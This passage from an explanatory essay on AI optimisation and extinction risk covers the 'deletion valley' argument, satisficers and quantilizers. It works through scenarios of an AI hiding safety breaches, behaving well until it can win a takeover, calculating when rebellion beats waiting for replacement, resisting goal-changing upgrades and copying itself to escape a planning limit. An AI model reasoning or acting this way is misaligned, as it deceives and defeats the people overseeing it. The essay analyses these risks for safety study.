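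The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Under this assumption, an AI that learned that people hate blackouts in Paris would have no reason to think they hate blackouts in Lyon. A second version of the theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes, so one example can cover a whole group, but the AI still can't learn anything about one group from another. Real preferences have far more structure, which could greatly reduce the information an AI needs.

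The same paper gives some support to stopping short of the optimum. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some objective containing very little information about people's preferences can lead to better results than acting at random, provided that the AI optimises it only weakly. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a useful level of optimisation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. They also leave open whether their results apply to systems that developers train for a limited time and then release with fixed parameters, as they do with most of today's language models.

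### The deletion valley

People can also interrupt an AI before it gets near its optimum. If an AI injures somebody to raise its score and people notice, they will probably switch it off and replace it with a version that behaves better. Some critics of the paperclip story argue that this makes it hard for training to produce an AI that causes extinction, because training would have to pass through a long series of AIs that did serious damage and were switched off.

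Suppose an AI that runs a warehouse scores 10 for honest work and 11 if it also hides small breaches of the safety rules. If it kills anyone, whether one person or a million, the company deletes it and it scores nothing. It scores a billion only if it defeats all of humanity. Training that improves the AI in small steps will take it from 10 to 11 and leave it there, much as the climber in the five-plan example stopped at the 5. The critics accept that some hidden harm is likely, but they think the range of plans that would get the AI deleted protects people from anything much worse.

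Another argument is that an AI would keep the habits it learned while it was weak. "Never kill" is a simpler rule than "never kill unless you can kill everyone", and nothing in training would favour adding the exception while killing everyone was impossible. A maximiser with a fixed goal would also have a reason to resist routine upgrades that changed the goal. Developers would find such an AI troublesome and keep the ones that accept changes.

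This argument assumes that AI improves slowly enough for weak versions to try something dangerous and fail. If one version can't take over a town and the next can take over the world, no AI gets deleted for trying anything in between. The argument also assumes that taking over the world is hard, since otherwise the valley would be narrow.

People must also notice the harm and object to it. An army that trains an AI for war may reward it for killing a hundred people and then a thousand, so the score rises where there would otherwise be a valley. A company may ignore an AI's crimes if they are profitable. Even well-meaning developers could teach the wrong lesson. "Never kill" and "never get caught killing" earn the same score if developers catch every offence, but if they miss one in ten and the missed offences raise the score, training can favour the second rule.

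The most important reply is that an AI that makes plans might detect what lies across the valley, even though a training process that takes small steps can't. Such an AI could behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky's point that a lack of opportunity doesn't show a lack of preference applies here, because the AI's good record would come entirely from a time when rebellion was hopeless.

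Whether waiting makes sense for such an AI depends on what its developers do in the meantime. Suppose honest work is worth 1 to it, a successful takeover is worth 1,000, and failure is worth nothing. It has a 1% chance of winning now, so an immediate attempt is worth 10. If its chance would rise to 50% in two years and it was sure to still be running, waiting would be worth about 500. But if there was a 99% chance that its developers would replace it before then with an AI that had different goals, waiting would be worth only about 6. It would then do better to rebel now, even though it would almost certainly fail in public.

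Frequent replacement can therefore expose a dangerous AI early, but only if the replacements don't share its goals. If they do, the AI loses little by letting them take over instead. Successive models from one company often go through similar training, so shared goals are a serious possibility. The valley is a good reason to doubt that trial and error in training will lead to extinction, but it gives much less protection against an AI that already has a dangerous goal and understands its situation.

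### Satisficers

Another way to keep an AI away from its optimum is to build one that doesn't search for it. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose score reaches a set level. For example, it might accept any plan that gives a glass of water at least a 99% chance of staying full until the evening. Filling the glass and checking it once would reach that level, so the AI wouldn't need to guard the glass against earthquakes.

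But killing everyone in the building would also be good enough, and a satisficer has no preference between the two plans, so its choice depends on how it searches. A search that begins with simple plans will probably find the harmless one first. On a harder task, there may be no harmless plan that reaches the required level. If people would shut the AI down once they learned what it was doing, even a modest goal could give it a reason to remove them.

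Yudkowsky also points out that a satisficer could reach its required level by building a maximiser, so nothing in its objective counts against doing that. He compares the satisficer to a very lazy person for whom the laziest option might be to create hard-working genies. In a similar example from *Most Functions*, developers limit an AI to a few seconds of planning, and it plans to copy its own code without the limit.

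This shows that a satisficer isn't reliably safe, but not that it would usually build a maximiser. Filling a glass, for example, is much easier than writing a powerful AI. The danger is greatest when the task is hard and powerful optimisers are easy to build, as in AI research.

### Quantilizers

A satisficer may choose any option above its threshold, however strange. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, designed the *quantilizer* to make strange options unlikely. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

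A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which lists actions and their probabilities, such as how likely human traders are to take each one. It ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. It imitates the traders when *q* is 1 and becomes a maximiser over the actions they might take as *q* approaches zero.

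Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 trading plans, and the plan with the highest expected profit would crash the market. The human has a 0.01% chance of choosing that plan, while a maximiser is certain to choose it. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so its chance is 1%. With *q* at 10%, it picks from the best 1,000 and its chance is 0.1%.

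The general guarantee follows from the definition. If the base distribution gives an action the probability *P*(*x*), a quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most *P*(*x*)/*q*. Let *c*(*x*) be the harm the action does that the objective leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the base distribution)/*q*.

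Quantilization doesn't require the designers to know which actions are harmful. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains that it gives the best guarantee available when the objective leaves out only harms and never benefits. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a heap. If only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely to be safe, but someone who optimises as hard as possible might pick the rotten one.

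Even a small multiple of a small risk may be too much when human survival is at stake. If the people in the base distribution would cause a global catastrophe once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% might do so once in ten million. After a million decisions, the total risk could be as high as 10%. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the AI chooses each step of a plan separately. At 1% per step, a sequence of three steps could be up to a million times more likely than under the base distribution.

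A quantilizer also needs a safe base distribution. Building a maximiser might not be rare enough in a distribution of human actions, an obvious choice, because people write optimisation software every day. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers among the decision-makers covered by their results on power-seeking, but those results can't hold for every base distribution, because a quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under its base distribution.

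The same restriction limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If human researchers would propose a particular cure for cancer once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer at 1% would propose it at most once in ten billion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimisation would significantly reduce performance, probably by too much to justify the safety benefit. A more promising approach, according to the paper, is to limit how far ahead an AI is rewarded for planning during training, which can prevent some elaborate schemes without weakening its performance on short tasks.

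### What would keep humans in a local optimum

Humans could survive indefinitely at a local optimum if an AI had nothing to gain by leaving it. If the AI can plan, this requires that no change within its reach, large or small, looks better than the present arrangement. A stronger AI has more changes within its reach, so it may leave a local optimum where a weaker one would stay.

Suppose an AI holds 1% of the resources within reach and people hold the rest. If it tries to take everything and fails, it is left with nothing. An AI whose score is proportional to its resources will try as soon as its chance of success exceeds 1%. If its score grows with the square root of its resources, its 1% share already gives it a tenth of the maximum score, so it will wait until its chance exceeds 10%. Larger shares and faster diminishing returns make the arrangement more stable.

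As the AI becomes more capable, its chance of a successful takeover will probably rise. To keep the arrangement stable, people would have to improve their defences at the same pace, offer the AI more, or give it an objective under which it gains nothing from a takeover. Its dependence on human labour could help for a while. An AI that is content with its share might still attack to make that share more secure, so it would also have to believe that fighting people is riskier than living with them.

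The arrangement would also have to survive changes in the AI. If an AI modifies itself or builds successors, the resulting AI could have a different objective, for which the arrangement is no longer an optimum. If there are many AIs, each must have a reason to stay in the arrangement, or the others must be able and willing to stop any that leaves. Even a 0.1% chance each year of something pushing the AI out of the local optimum would add up to a 63% chance within a thousand years.
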